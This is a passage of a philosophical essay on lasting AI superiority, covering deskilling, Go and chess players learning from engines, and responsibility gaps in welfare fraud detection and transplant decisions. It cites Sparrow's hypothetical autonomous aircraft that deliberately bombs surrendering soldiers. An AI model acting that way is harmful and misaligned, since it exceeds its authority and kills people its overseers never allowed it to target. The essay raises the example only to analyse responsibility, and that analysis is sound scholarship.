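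However, choosing goals well usually depends on seeing what they lead to. Under that instruction, the adviser might repeatedly put patients aged 60 or over behind younger ones. A committee member who read the files might find this unfair to people who had waited for years and propose a different goal, while one who saw only the annual total of years saved would have no reason to object. Aristotle thought that people wish for ends and deliberate about how to achieve them. Everyone on the committee wants to treat patients fairly, and they need practical wisdom mostly to work out what fairness requires in a particular case. If they only chose the goals, they would miss most of that practice.

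AI's lasting superiority could also extend to choosing goals. An AI adviser might predict better than the committee's members which goal they would endorse after seeing ten years of results. The members would then have the same reason to defer to it about goals as about files. Raz made an exception for matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, but the committee's goals are unlikely to be among them.

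Deciding what to delegate raises the same difficulty. If the adviser were better at telling which files needed human attention, the hospital would have a reason to let it sort them. The hospital could keep the authority to take that task back, but might go decades without using it if the adviser kept doing well.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that delegation can free judgment for harder matters. They treat judgment as a resource that people use up and replenish, for instance by sleeping. Their main example is a military commander who faces a growing threat. While she can handle all the important decisions herself, she should not use opaque systems, whose workings she can't inspect. If a second front would exhaust her, she may delegate a limited task, such as shooting down incoming missiles, and save her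 judgment for her other decisions.

Wood and Rebera also use this rule to address deskilling. They imagine a meter that shows 100 when a person's judgment is fresh and 0 when it is exhausted. If the commander has delegated anything, her meter should be near 0 at the end of the day. If it still shows 60, she delegated too much and should think about why. People who followed the rule would get a lot of practice, because they would delegate only when they were close to their limits. But Wood and Rebera admit that people might always delegate the same task first, because delegating it saves the most judgment, and that there is no sure way to keep them from losing their skill at it.

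The rule depends on their belief that people notice things machines miss. For example, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier, while a person sees that he is bathing and hesitates to kill him. If machines became better at noticing such things too, exhaustion would no longer be the only reason to delegate. The commander could save lives by handing over decisions while her meter still showed 100. Their rule is therefore more useful while people are still better at some important decisions than it would be under lasting AI superiority.

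### What Go and chess players learned from machines

People can also learn from a machine that is better than they are. Machines have beaten the best human players at chess since the late 1990s and at Go since 2016, so these games offer the longest record of what happens to people's skill afterwards.

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo, a later superhuman program, estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the program's own choice. A move's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that left a player with a 47 per cent chance when KataGo's would have given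 her 50 scored 97. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016 and 2017.

Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, a move that made the sequence new scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, with player and move number held constant. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, so new moves scored almost as well as the others on average.

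Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves by removing the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves had still improved. Moves after the twentieth had also improved, although by then 99 per cent of games differed from every earlier game in the records. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred moves. These results suggest that players had learned something general, which could have been a set of useful patterns or a deeper understanding. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and it doesn't establish that the new moves caused the improvement.

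*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that Go players seemed to improve when they could observe an AI's reasoning. Seeing a superior player's moves may not be enough to learn from that player.

Later research makes the change look less dramatic. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how far the fights on a board depend on one another. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as a network, and linked two of them more strongly if a random extra stone tended to change the outlook for both. They call the resulting score tension, and when it is high, a single move can affect several parts of the board. Professionals' games have had more tension since 2016, and in this respect they now resemble those of strong programs.

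But the rise began around 2008, when programs were still weaker than professionals. Tension isn't a measure of skill, since beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce even more. In evenly balanced positions, professionals' error rates rose steadily through the late middle of the game, while the programs' rates seemed to stay low. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that people have learned to play in more complex positions but still find them harder to handle than machines do. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reports that, compared with four centuries of recorded games, superhuman AI disrupted Go openings only modestly and briefly.

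Most people are unlikely to study as hard as top professionals, who have the time and motivation to do so. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 players for more than five years on the chess website Lichess, where anyone can have an engine assess every move of a finished game for free. Players analysed an average of 1.2 of their first 50 games, and most analysed none. Those who used the engine improved more, but they were also more motivated and skilled to begin with. After accounting for this, Riedl and Bogert found that the feedback had no effect on learning on average. Stronger players used it more often and more productively, so it widened the gap between them and weaker players.

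This finding applies to feedback that people can choose to use, and Riedl and Bogert could not measure how carefully anyone studied it. Chess engines are also poor teachers for many players. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that they often recommend sequences that most players cannot follow. Better teaching may help. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), researchers extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters through example positions. All the grandmasters then solved more puzzles than before, though the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

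If everyone learns from the same teacher, they may start to think alike. Riedl and Bogert used 42 major updates to the website as natural experiments and concluded that the engine's feedback reduced the variety of strategies people played. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60 per cent of the chess experts agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style. Similarly, a committee whose members had all learned from one AI adviser would tend to miss whatever the adviser missed.

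### A coach for practical wisdom

Go players learn from programs how to win, a much narrower skill than practical wisdom. The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argued in their 2022 paper *AI and Phronesis* that AI is more likely to weaken practical wisdom than to teach it. In *Against Moral Deference*, an article in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, Yang (2026) sets out this worry and tries to answer it.

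Eisikovits and Feldman think something would still be troubling about AI even if its decisions became fairer than people's, because people develop practical wisdom by making everyday decisions, such as whom to hire or lend money to. On Aristotle's view, exercising practical wisdom is part of living well, not merely a way to get good results. A machine that made these decisions for people would therefore take away part of a good life even if it never made a mistake.

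Yang answers that people can benefit from a machine's advice without deferring to it. The philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku had already distinguished deferring from heeding, which means paying close attention to advice while making the decision oneself. Yang adds that heeding AI could improve people's practical wisdom. In one example, a hospital ethics committee allocates organs. AI could gather the medical records, check them for inconsistencies and estimate survival, so that the members could concentrate on fairness. When the AI's conclusion differed from theirs, they would have to examine its reasoning, and they would learn something whichever conclusion was right.

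Yang argues that the members would do this because they would remain responsible. Aristotle held that people learn virtue partly through pleasure and pain, for example by feeling ashamed when they act badly. A machine without conscious experience can't feel shame or regret, so Yang thinks that it can't grasp why a patient's death matters and that blaming it makes no sense. People therefore can't pass their responsibility to the machine, which gives them a strong incentive to stay involved.

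But being responsible may also give people a reason to defer. If a patient dies after a member overrides an adviser with an excellent record, she will find it hard to explain herself, whereas if she had followed the adviser, her colleagues would probably say that anyone would have done the same. Fear of blame could lead her to study the file or simply to agree, depending on what her colleagues expect.

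Yang also argues that advisers would have to be almost perfect before people could trust them alone, because moral decisions often involve several judgments in a row. A system that gets each judgment right 95 per cent of the time will get five in a row right about 77 per cent of the time and ten in a row about 60 per cent. This is correct if the errors are independent, but by the same calculation people would do much worse. A person who gets each judgment right 80 per cent of the time would get ten in a row right only 11 per cent of the time, so long chains of judgments strengthen the case for deferring to the system.

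Yang considers the objection that people may know that thinking for themselves is good for them and still not do it, just as they stay in their armchair knowing a walk would refresh them. Yang replies that moral decisions usually matter more than a walk. Another objection is that people may acquire practical wisdom partly through the routine work they hand over. Yang would therefore limit children's reliance on AI and trust adults to go back to the routine work when they need practice. Adults can do that only if they notice that their judgment is getting worse. Students in the Turkish mathematics experiment overestimated how much they had learned with AI even though they had a test coming, and adults usually have no such test to show them a decline.

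Yang's proposal would most help a committee that had already decided to keep reading files. The members could then treat every disagreement with the adviser as a lesson. But the proposal gives them little reason to keep their authority if the adviser is reliably better. Disagreements are also only part of their work, and if they looked closely only when the adviser disagreed, they would get no practice on the files where they and the adviser made the same mistake.

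### Why games are different

Chess and Go players still practise judgment, although programs play better than they do. Tournament rules forbid players to consult a program during a game, so they have to choose every move themselves. Opponents exploit their mistakes within minutes, and players can review the game with an engine that evening. They therefore still learn from the results of their own decisions, and they also get excellent feedback from the engine.

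People accept this rule because they care who wins. A spectator who wanted only the best moves would watch two programs play each other. *Chess_db* (2026) notes that chess has become much more popular, particularly since 2020, even though a phone can now beat the world champion. Patients don't care whether the committee or the adviser gets the credit. If members decided without their more accurate adviser, more patients would get the wrong decision.

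A committee could keep some of the benefits of tournament play without harming patients. Members could vote before seeing the adviser's recommendation and then follow it, or they could practise on old files. The table compares these options with tournaments and with real decisions made without help.

| Kind of practice | Whose decision takes effect | When feedback comes | Who suffers from a mistake |
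|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament chess or Go | The player's | Within minutes or hours | The player |
| Old files | Nobody's | Within minutes | Nobody |
| Voting first, then following the adviser | The adviser's | At once from the adviser, after years from the patient | Nobody, if the adviser is right |
| Deciding real files alone | The committee's | After years | The patient |

Old files have an advantage over live cases because the hospital already knows what happened to the patients, so a member could see the results of a hundred decisions in a week. She still would not learn how a patient who was refused a liver would have fared with one.

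### Keeping superior minds off the playing field

People could also reserve some real decisions for themselves, just as chess players hold tournaments only for humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defended a version of this idea in *Amputation of Destiny*, a 2008 essay about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens are healthy and rich and live for about 400 years. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds run the society, and anyone who wants something can ask a Mind how to get it.

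Yudkowsky thinks the Minds have taken over the role of main character. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children who supposedly help him. The Culture tries to give its citizens a purpose by helping less advanced societies, but the Minds could do this faster and better, so Yudkowsky doesn't think this work can justify the citizens' lives. He concludes that people with ordinary human emotions should not have to compete with superintelligent minds in the same activities. Either such minds should stay out of those activities, or people would need different emotions.

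He doesn't want to ban superior intelligence. He would let people grow more intelligent at a pace that suits them and decide later what other minds to create. In the meantime, a superintelligence without conscious experience might provide health and safety without becoming a participant in human life. It could still displace people, since an AI that advises on transplants can make a committee unnecessary whether or not the AI is conscious. His proposal therefore depends on how much the system leaves people to do.

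Many readers of the essay disagreed in the comments. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky mostly stated his intuitions, which other people might not share. Yudkowsky asked what other kind of argument anyone could make about what is worth wanting for its own sake. Another reader doubted that people want to do everything for themselves, since most of us call a plumber when a tap breaks. This is a fair point about tasks that are only a means to an end, but people who call a plumber still decide many other things. Some readers didn't mind being minor characters, which most people already are in world history.

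Others thought people could live alongside superior minds without being harmed, and pointed out that people still play chess. One reader recalled a scene from a later Culture novel, *Look to Windward*, in which the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write music as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement. The reader also remembered a comparison with climbing a mountain when one could take a helicopter to the top.

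People could keep making music and climbing mountains even if AI were better at both, because the value lies largely in doing them. That reason doesn't extend to transplants, where a surgeon who chose a harder method for the challenge would be risking someone else's life. Many decisions that call for moral judgment aren't made mainly for their own sake either, so this reason for people to keep making them wouldn't apply.

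Keeping superior minds away would also require someone to enforce the rule. One commenter pointed out that somebody would want to become as intelligent as possible right away, and others would have to hurry to keep up. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could separate people who grew too fast from everyone else, or slow down their experience of time. Another reader thought that people needed the Minds to protect them from would-be tyrants. In both cases a superior mind would still be in charge, even if it never took part in people's activities.

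### The enclosure objection

*The Solved World*, an essay in the newsletter The Slow Panic, objects to reserved decisions for this reason. It accepts that AI should cure diseases and relieve poverty, but argues that people also need the "resistance of reality", the possibility that their choices will fail in ways that nobody will put right. If a superintelligence decided which choices to leave to people, and how difficult to make them, it would also set the limits of their freedom. People would still be confined, however large and comfortable the areas left to them, just as a slave whose master never punishes her is still a slave because he could.

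On this view, it matters who chooses which decisions are reserved for people and who can change that choice. If a country's citizens decided that only people may sit on juries, and could enforce or repeal that rule, they would have limited the machines themselves. If a superintelligence kept juries going because it thought they were good for people, the arrangement would be closer to a nature reserve, even though the jurors might do exactly the same work. *The Solved World* doubts that people could design and enforce such limits on a system they can't fully understand. That doubt is reasonable, but it concerns people's power over the system more than the value of reserving decisions.

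The objection is also about freedom, whereas the worry about practice is about learning, and people can learn well within limits that someone else sets. Parents decide which choices to leave to an eight-year-old, and the child develops better judgment by making them. But a good parent gradually removes the limits, because the child will one day have to manage alone. A permanently superior caretaker would never have that reason to remove them.

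### Whether practice needs real stakes

Exercises might not teach everything people learn from real decisions. People usually try harder when a decision has consequences, but exercises can easily have consequences too. A hospital could pay members for good verdicts on old files or make promotion depend on those verdicts. Chess players, for example, work extremely hard for ratings and prizes.

Real cases can also surprise everyone, including whoever assigned them. In an exercise, the designer chooses which facts go into the file, so a member may learn to guess what the designer had in mind. Old files partly avoid this problem because nobody wrote them as a test. But a member working from an old file still can't call the patient to ask why he missed his appointments, and knowing when to call is part of good judgment.

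Regret is harder to reproduce. If Aristotle is right that people learn virtue partly through shame and pain, a member who wrongly refuses a patient in an exercise misses something, because she knows nobody died. She may learn to recognise the mistake without learning to take it seriously. But people can also learn the wrong lesson from regret. A doctor who has lost one patient to a rare complication may suspect it too often afterwards. No experiment seems to have compared the moral judgment of people trained on real decisions with that of people trained on equally good exercises, so nobody knows how much real stakes add.

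The hospital could try to keep real stakes while limiting the damage by having the adviser let the committee's decisions stand unless they were seriously wrong. A driving instructor does something similar when he lets a pupil drive on real roads and uses a second brake pedal only to prevent a crash. Members would then make real mistakes, though only small ones, and they might become careless if they came to rely on the adviser to step in.

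It could also leave a fixed share of files entirely to the committee. If members decided one file in ten and remained 80 per cent accurate, against the adviser's 95, there would be 1.5 more wrong decisions per 100 files. In the illustrative model of learning and forgetting, however, deciding one case in ten leads to a long-run skill of only 0.29, compared with 0.80 for deciding them all. Deciding half would raise it to 0.67 but add 7.5 wrong decisions per 100 files. Exercises could make up part of the difference, so that members could use the real files to learn what exercises can't teach.

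Teaching hospitals already let trainees operate under supervision, even though an experienced surgeon might do slightly better, because future patients will need surgeons. If AI superiority lasted, future patients would no longer need human judgment to get good decisions. A hospital that reserved some cases for doctors to judge would have to give those patients another reason for the extra risk.

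## Answering for decisions one could not have made

A hospital that let a better AI adviser decide every transplant case would still owe reasons to the patients it turned down, and someone would have to give them. Danaher describes a simpler case of this difficulty, in which an official refuses someone welfare because an algorithm suspects fraud. It is simpler because one person signs the decision.

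Suppose a woman applies to renew her housing benefit. The agency's system compares her bank records with millions of earlier claims and flags her claim as probable fraud. The official handling it has seven minutes for each file. He sees the flag but no explanation, and refuses the claim. The woman's sister sends her £300 a month to pay a carer for their mother, and the system has treated this money as undeclared income. The woman comes to the office and asks why she has lost her benefit.

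### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for something only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who says in the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that actions done under force or out of ignorance are not voluntary. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) combines the conditions, requiring that a responsible person know the particular facts surrounding her action and be able to choose freely between suitable alternatives on the basis of those facts.

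The official had some control, because his screen let him approve the claim. But he didn't know about the sister or why the system suspected fraud, so he had no grounds of his own for choosing either button. If a manager had to confirm every override, the official had less control than it appeared from his screen.

He can truthfully tell the woman that he followed the agency's procedure and had nothing against her. This explains his conduct but doesn't answer her question about her benefit.

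### "The system is more reliable than I am"

The official might add that the system is more reliable than he is, but even if that is true, most of the people it flags could be innocent. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and the system correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind, fraudulent and honest. It flags 19 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones. An official who is right 80 per cent of the time on both kinds would flag 16 fraudulent claims and 196 honest ones. The system makes 50 mistakes and he makes 200, but 49 of the 68 people it flags, or 72 per cent, have done nothing wrong.

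A superior system would take into account how rare fraud is and flag fewer claims. If 95 in 100 of its flags were correct, the official's answer would be much better, since the agency would rarely refuse honest people. But the woman knows she is one of the five flagged wrongly, and the figure contains no claim about her that she could dispute. If the official could tell her that she had failed to declare £300 a month, she could bring her sister's bank statements the next morning.

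People do accept answers of this kind elsewhere. A doctor who says that a blood test is 99 per cent reliable doesn't usually have to explain the chemistry. But she isn't accusing the patient of anything, and someone at the laboratory could explain the test if asked. An accusation seems to need more than evidence of reliability. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, but it seems wrong for a court to make him pay on that ground alone, because the figure isn't based on anything he did.

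The official is in a better position than the rodeo's organiser, because the system examined the woman's own records and might well have cleared her if they had been different. But he is not in as good a position as a colleague who could say what in those records counted against her. His answer gives the agency a reason to use the system and gives him a reason to follow it, but she can't learn from it what she is supposed to have done.

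Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, thinks the official should have considered his reasons before he refused the claim. She argues that philosophers focus too much on whom to blame after the harm and too little on what a responsible person does while deciding. In her example, someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal she can't see, and an AI system with a high success rate gives her the probability that it is a dog. But every wolf in the system's training photographs stood in snow, so the system classifies animals by their background. She doesn't know that the success rate holds only for similar photographs. Similarly, a fraud detector trained on fraudsters who often received regular transfers may flag people whose relatives regularly send them money.

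Babushkina also denies that relying on AI excuses anyone. Unlike someone with a gun to her head or caught in a hurricane, she writes, a person using an AI system remains free and can find out what she needs to know. Such a person may even be to blame for letting her own knowledge decay. This is fair to an official who used to investigate claims and stopped bothering, but less fair to his successor, who never learned what a fraudulent claim looks like because the system was already making the decisions when he joined. He may have access to the information but be unable to use it.

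### Matthias's gap

If the official couldn't have known better, the woman might hold the agency responsible, or the company that built the system. Matthias thinks that when a machine learns, it may be that none of them is responsible. An operator can learn from the manual what an ordinary machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by using it as described. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

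Learning machines break this arrangement because nobody wrote the rules they follow. Matthias imagines a lift that studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own program. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that nobody could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its program since leaving the factory. The programmer can't directly see what a neural network has learned, and a machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors in order to learn. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, meaning that there is a growing class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to take responsibility for.

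He thinks human supervision won't close the gap when the machine works too fast or has an informational advantage over its supervisor. Persistent superiority would give machines that advantage almost everywhere. People would have fewer errors to answer for, but those nearest to each error would be less able to explain it. He doesn't think statistics help either. An executive who lost half an hour because of a lift can't work out who is responsible from the fact that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly.

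Matthias's argument proves less than it may seem to, because people can be responsible for a risk without predicting the particular harm. A farmer who leaves a gate open doesn't know whom his bull will injure. The agency likewise knew that its system would sometimes accuse honest people. It can explain why it accepted that error rate and whether it gave those people a quick way to appeal. Matthias concedes part of this in his notes, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, and that society as a whole chooses to use some risky technologies. The agency could also reduce the responsibility gap by using a system that stops learning before officials rely on it, so that it could at least test the version they use. There may still be nobody who can say why the system picked out this woman.

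Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, thinks a gap of this kind can be reason enough not to use a machine. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow considers the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine itself, and argues that it would be unjust or pointless to hold any of them responsible. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the people who built it or gave it orders, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold a machine responsible either.

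Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. The relatives of those killed are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. He accepts that accidents sometimes cause deaths that nobody can justly answer for, but he rejects any weapon that typically causes such deaths. Requiring human approval for each attack would solve the problem for a time. But he expects armies to drop the requirement, because the military advantages that lead them to build such weapons also favour letting the weapons choose their targets.

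Sparrow's distinction between accidents and normal practice also applies to the agency, although losing housing benefit is far less serious than being killed and his argument concerns machines far more independent than a fraud detector. The agency has made a mistake if it occasionally loses a file and can't explain a refusal, but when its ordinary procedure produces refusals that nobody can explain, it has decided that it doesn't owe the people it refuses an explanation.

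### The moral crumple zone

When nobody had much control over an accident, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of its human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators could not see in the control room how much water the system held, and they concluded from a misleading reading that it held too much. They shut off pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the designers had not given them the information they needed,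 and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged part.

In aviation, a US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, even though software controls it for most of the flight. Elish argues that control has spread to designers and machines while responsibility has stayed with the pilot. She isn't against automation, which has made flying much safer.

The official could easily end up in the same position. His name is on the letter, and an inquiry would find that he had the power to approve the claim and didn't use it. But Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, faulty software caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Its operators had no way of seeing the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer.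 Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Wrongful refusals of benefit come to light slowly, one at a time, so the official may be less likely to be blamed than a pilot. If he is blamed, the woman will have someone to be angry with but still no explanation for the refusal.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what would keep people responsible for what such systems do. They build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this theory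 to machines with two conditions:

- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. If the facts had been different in a morally important way, the system would have behaved differently.
- Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

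The fraud detector fails the tracking condition in the woman's case because it responds to regular transfers, while the agency wants to stop people who hide their income. It may also fail the tracing condition. Suppose its engineers know that it can't tell wages from family help, but assume that officials check. The officials know that they will have to answer for refusals, but assume that the system can tell the difference. Then no single person both understands the system's limits and knows that they will have to answer for its refusals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same kind of gap between programmers and military commanders. An agency could close this gap by training its officials or by making its engineers answer complaints.

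Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so a superior system could in principle meet both. It should do better at tracking than any official, since it would notice more of the facts that matter. Tracing is more likely to be the difficulty. Someone can understand what a system does well and badly without being able to do its job, as a football coach can assess a striker she could never replace, but they have to know what doing the job badly would look like. Agency staff who had never judged a claim might read the woman's file and not see that anything had gone wrong.

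### Whether there is a gap

Several philosophers think that talk of a responsibility gap is mistaken or exaggerated. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* distinguishes those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who worry about them. Daniel Tigard, one of the doubters, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is a flexible practice. People can adapt it to new technology, so it can still apply when a machine comes between a person and a harm. For instance, they might demand explanations of a system's behaviour, and correct or withdraw the system if it behaves badly.

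Maximilian Kiener reaches a similar conclusion by another route. His *AI and Responsibility* argues that AI creates an abundance of responsible people, and that the real challenge is dealing with so many of them. In the woman's case, a minister approved the system, a company sold it, a manager allowed seven minutes per file and an official signed the letter. Each of them could have acted differently. Abundance seems to describe most present cases better than a responsibility gap does. But it may make little practical difference to the woman, because each of the four can refer her to another.

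Someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, argues that people cannot make themselves liable to blame and punishment in this way, but can make themselves answerable, even after the harm has happened. If the head of the agency promises to answer for the refusal, the woman is owed an investigation, an account of why the agency uses the system and probably an apology. But promising to answer for a decision does not help anyone understand it, and how much that person can explain depends on what anyone is able to find out.

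Perhaps people could do without some of this. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) asks whether it would be so bad if nobody deserved blame for a harm. Much of what blame achieves can be achieved in other ways. New Zealand, for example, has compensated accident victims since 1974 without first establishing who was at fault. The agency could likewise repay the woman with interest and correct the system without blaming anyone, though she would probably still want to know why it had accused her of fraud.

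Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. His moral patiency argument treats the loss of human agency as a danger, but *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility can also be a burden people are better off without. Some choices are tragic because important values conflict and every option wrongs somebody. People may pretend that such a choice was easy, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. A machine could make the choice without suffering as a person would.

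This argument is somewhat persuasive for the transplant committee when two patients have equally good claims to one liver. It doesn't work for the woman, because she either committed fraud or didn't, and the agency got it wrong. The argument works best for tragic choices, but these are also where AI superiority matters least, because there may be no better answer for the machine to find and a lottery would spare the committee just as much guilt.

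### When independent judgment looks negligent

Now suppose the system has been better than the officials for years, and everyone knows it. An official reads the woman's file, thinks the transfers look like family help and wants to approve the claim. Before the system existed, this would have been ordinary diligence. Now he would be overruling a system he knows is usually right when they disagree. The table shows what he can expect.

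| | The system was right | The system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| He followed it | Nobody complains | The woman loses her benefit, and he says that he followed the better judge |
| He overrode it | The agency pays a fraudster, and he has to explain why he thought he knew better | The woman gets her money, and probably nobody notices |

An official who cares about his career will follow the AI system even when he has good reason to doubt it, because he fears being blamed for overriding it. Unless the agency reviews his successful overrides as well as the ones that turn out badly, its records will make independent judgment look worse than it is.

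In a 1999 documentary, a journalist blamed the Three Mile Island operators in this way, saying that if they had not intervened, "the plant would have saved itself". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that pilots normally defer to collision-avoidance systems in split-second emergencies, but can override them for particular reasons, such as seeing that the other pilot is ignoring his own system. A pilot who overrode the system on a hunch and caused a crash could offer very little in his defence.

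Negligence law could push other professions in the same direction, because courts compare what someone did with what a reasonably careful person would have done with the means available. In the American case of *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. The court held their owners liable even though radios were not yet standard on tugs. The law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued in 2019 that malpractice law would similarly come to require doctors to use diagnostic systems that outperform them. They feared that doctors would then rely too much on the systems, and that fewer people would be able to catch the systems' mistakes.

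Some evidence suggests that jurors would think this way. In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked people to imagine being jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had found the abnormality. This doesn't show that courts treat every override as negligent, and the full reversal is still a prediction. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, will require that people who oversee high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, can disregard or reverse a system's output. But the legal power to override a system does not protect an official from criticism for using it.

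The reversal is also partly justified. Someone who overrules a better judge out of pride wrongs the people his mistakes hurt. The agency could distinguish him from an official with specific grounds by asking each to write down what information he has that the system may lack. An official who had seen the sister's bank statements would then have a good defence even if the claim turned out to be fraudulent. But this works only while officials can tell good grounds from bad ones, and they get less practice at that if they have learned that it is safer to agree with the system.

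### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Psychologists can ask people whether they feel responsible, but can't directly measure whether they are. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) did this with 274 people who watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants had a few seconds to choose among six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions available to some participants. For others, it greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency the drone crashed whatever participants did, and they then rated their own responsibility.

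Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. They were largely right to feel less responsible, because they could only accept the AI's choice or do nothing and so had less control. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI makes people deny responsibility they really have.

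Participants who could choose between two actions felt about as responsible as those who could choose among six. Faas and colleagues find this encouraging, because designers could remove dangerous options without making people feel that the decision isn't theirs. But they warn against pseudo-choices, options that make no real difference. An agency could give the official an "approve" button and a "refer" button, and then refuse every claim he referred. He might feel responsible while deciding nothing. In the experiment, restricting people's choices improved their decisions only when they had no choice left, and then they felt less responsible.

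The experiment is less clear about whether people shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the paper's summary, their ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but in the results those ratings differed significantly between people with one action and people with six. The participants were also volunteers with no real drone at stake, so an official who had to face the woman might feel differently.

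*How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, distinguishes legal and moral responsibility from what the philosopher Hans Jonas called the sense of responsibility, which leads people to think ahead about what their actions may do to others. The article claims that AI weakens this sense, and reports a study of drivers of self-driving cars. The more drivers trusted the car, the less they kept track of what was happening around them. Their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong. They generally accepted that they were responsible, but became less prepared to do what their responsibility required.

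Sarah Baldeo studied how much 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada felt their ideas were their own when they did simulated office tasks with AI. According to Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking*, people who relied heavily on the AI were more likely to feel that it was doing the thinking for them. They also had less confidence in their own reasoning and felt less ownership of their ideas. Those who edited, questioned or rejected its suggestions reported more confidence and ownership. Participants chose how to use the AI, so people who were already confident may have been more willing to challenge it. The feeling that the AI did the thinking may also be accurate when someone accepts its first draft.

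All three sources therefore show changes in how people see their part in a decision or prepare for it, but none shows that anyone stopped being responsible. Someone can be fully responsible without feeling it, as a careless driver often is, and an operator in a moral crumple zone may feel guilty about something she could hardly have prevented. But whether people feel responsible can affect whether anyone is able to answer for a decision. Tracing requires someone who realises that others may hold her to account, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want such people in place mainly so that they will act before harm occurs. An official who no longer feels that refusals are his doing has less reason to open the woman's file, and if he never opens it, he can't explain the refusal to her.

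## Self-government when machines administer better

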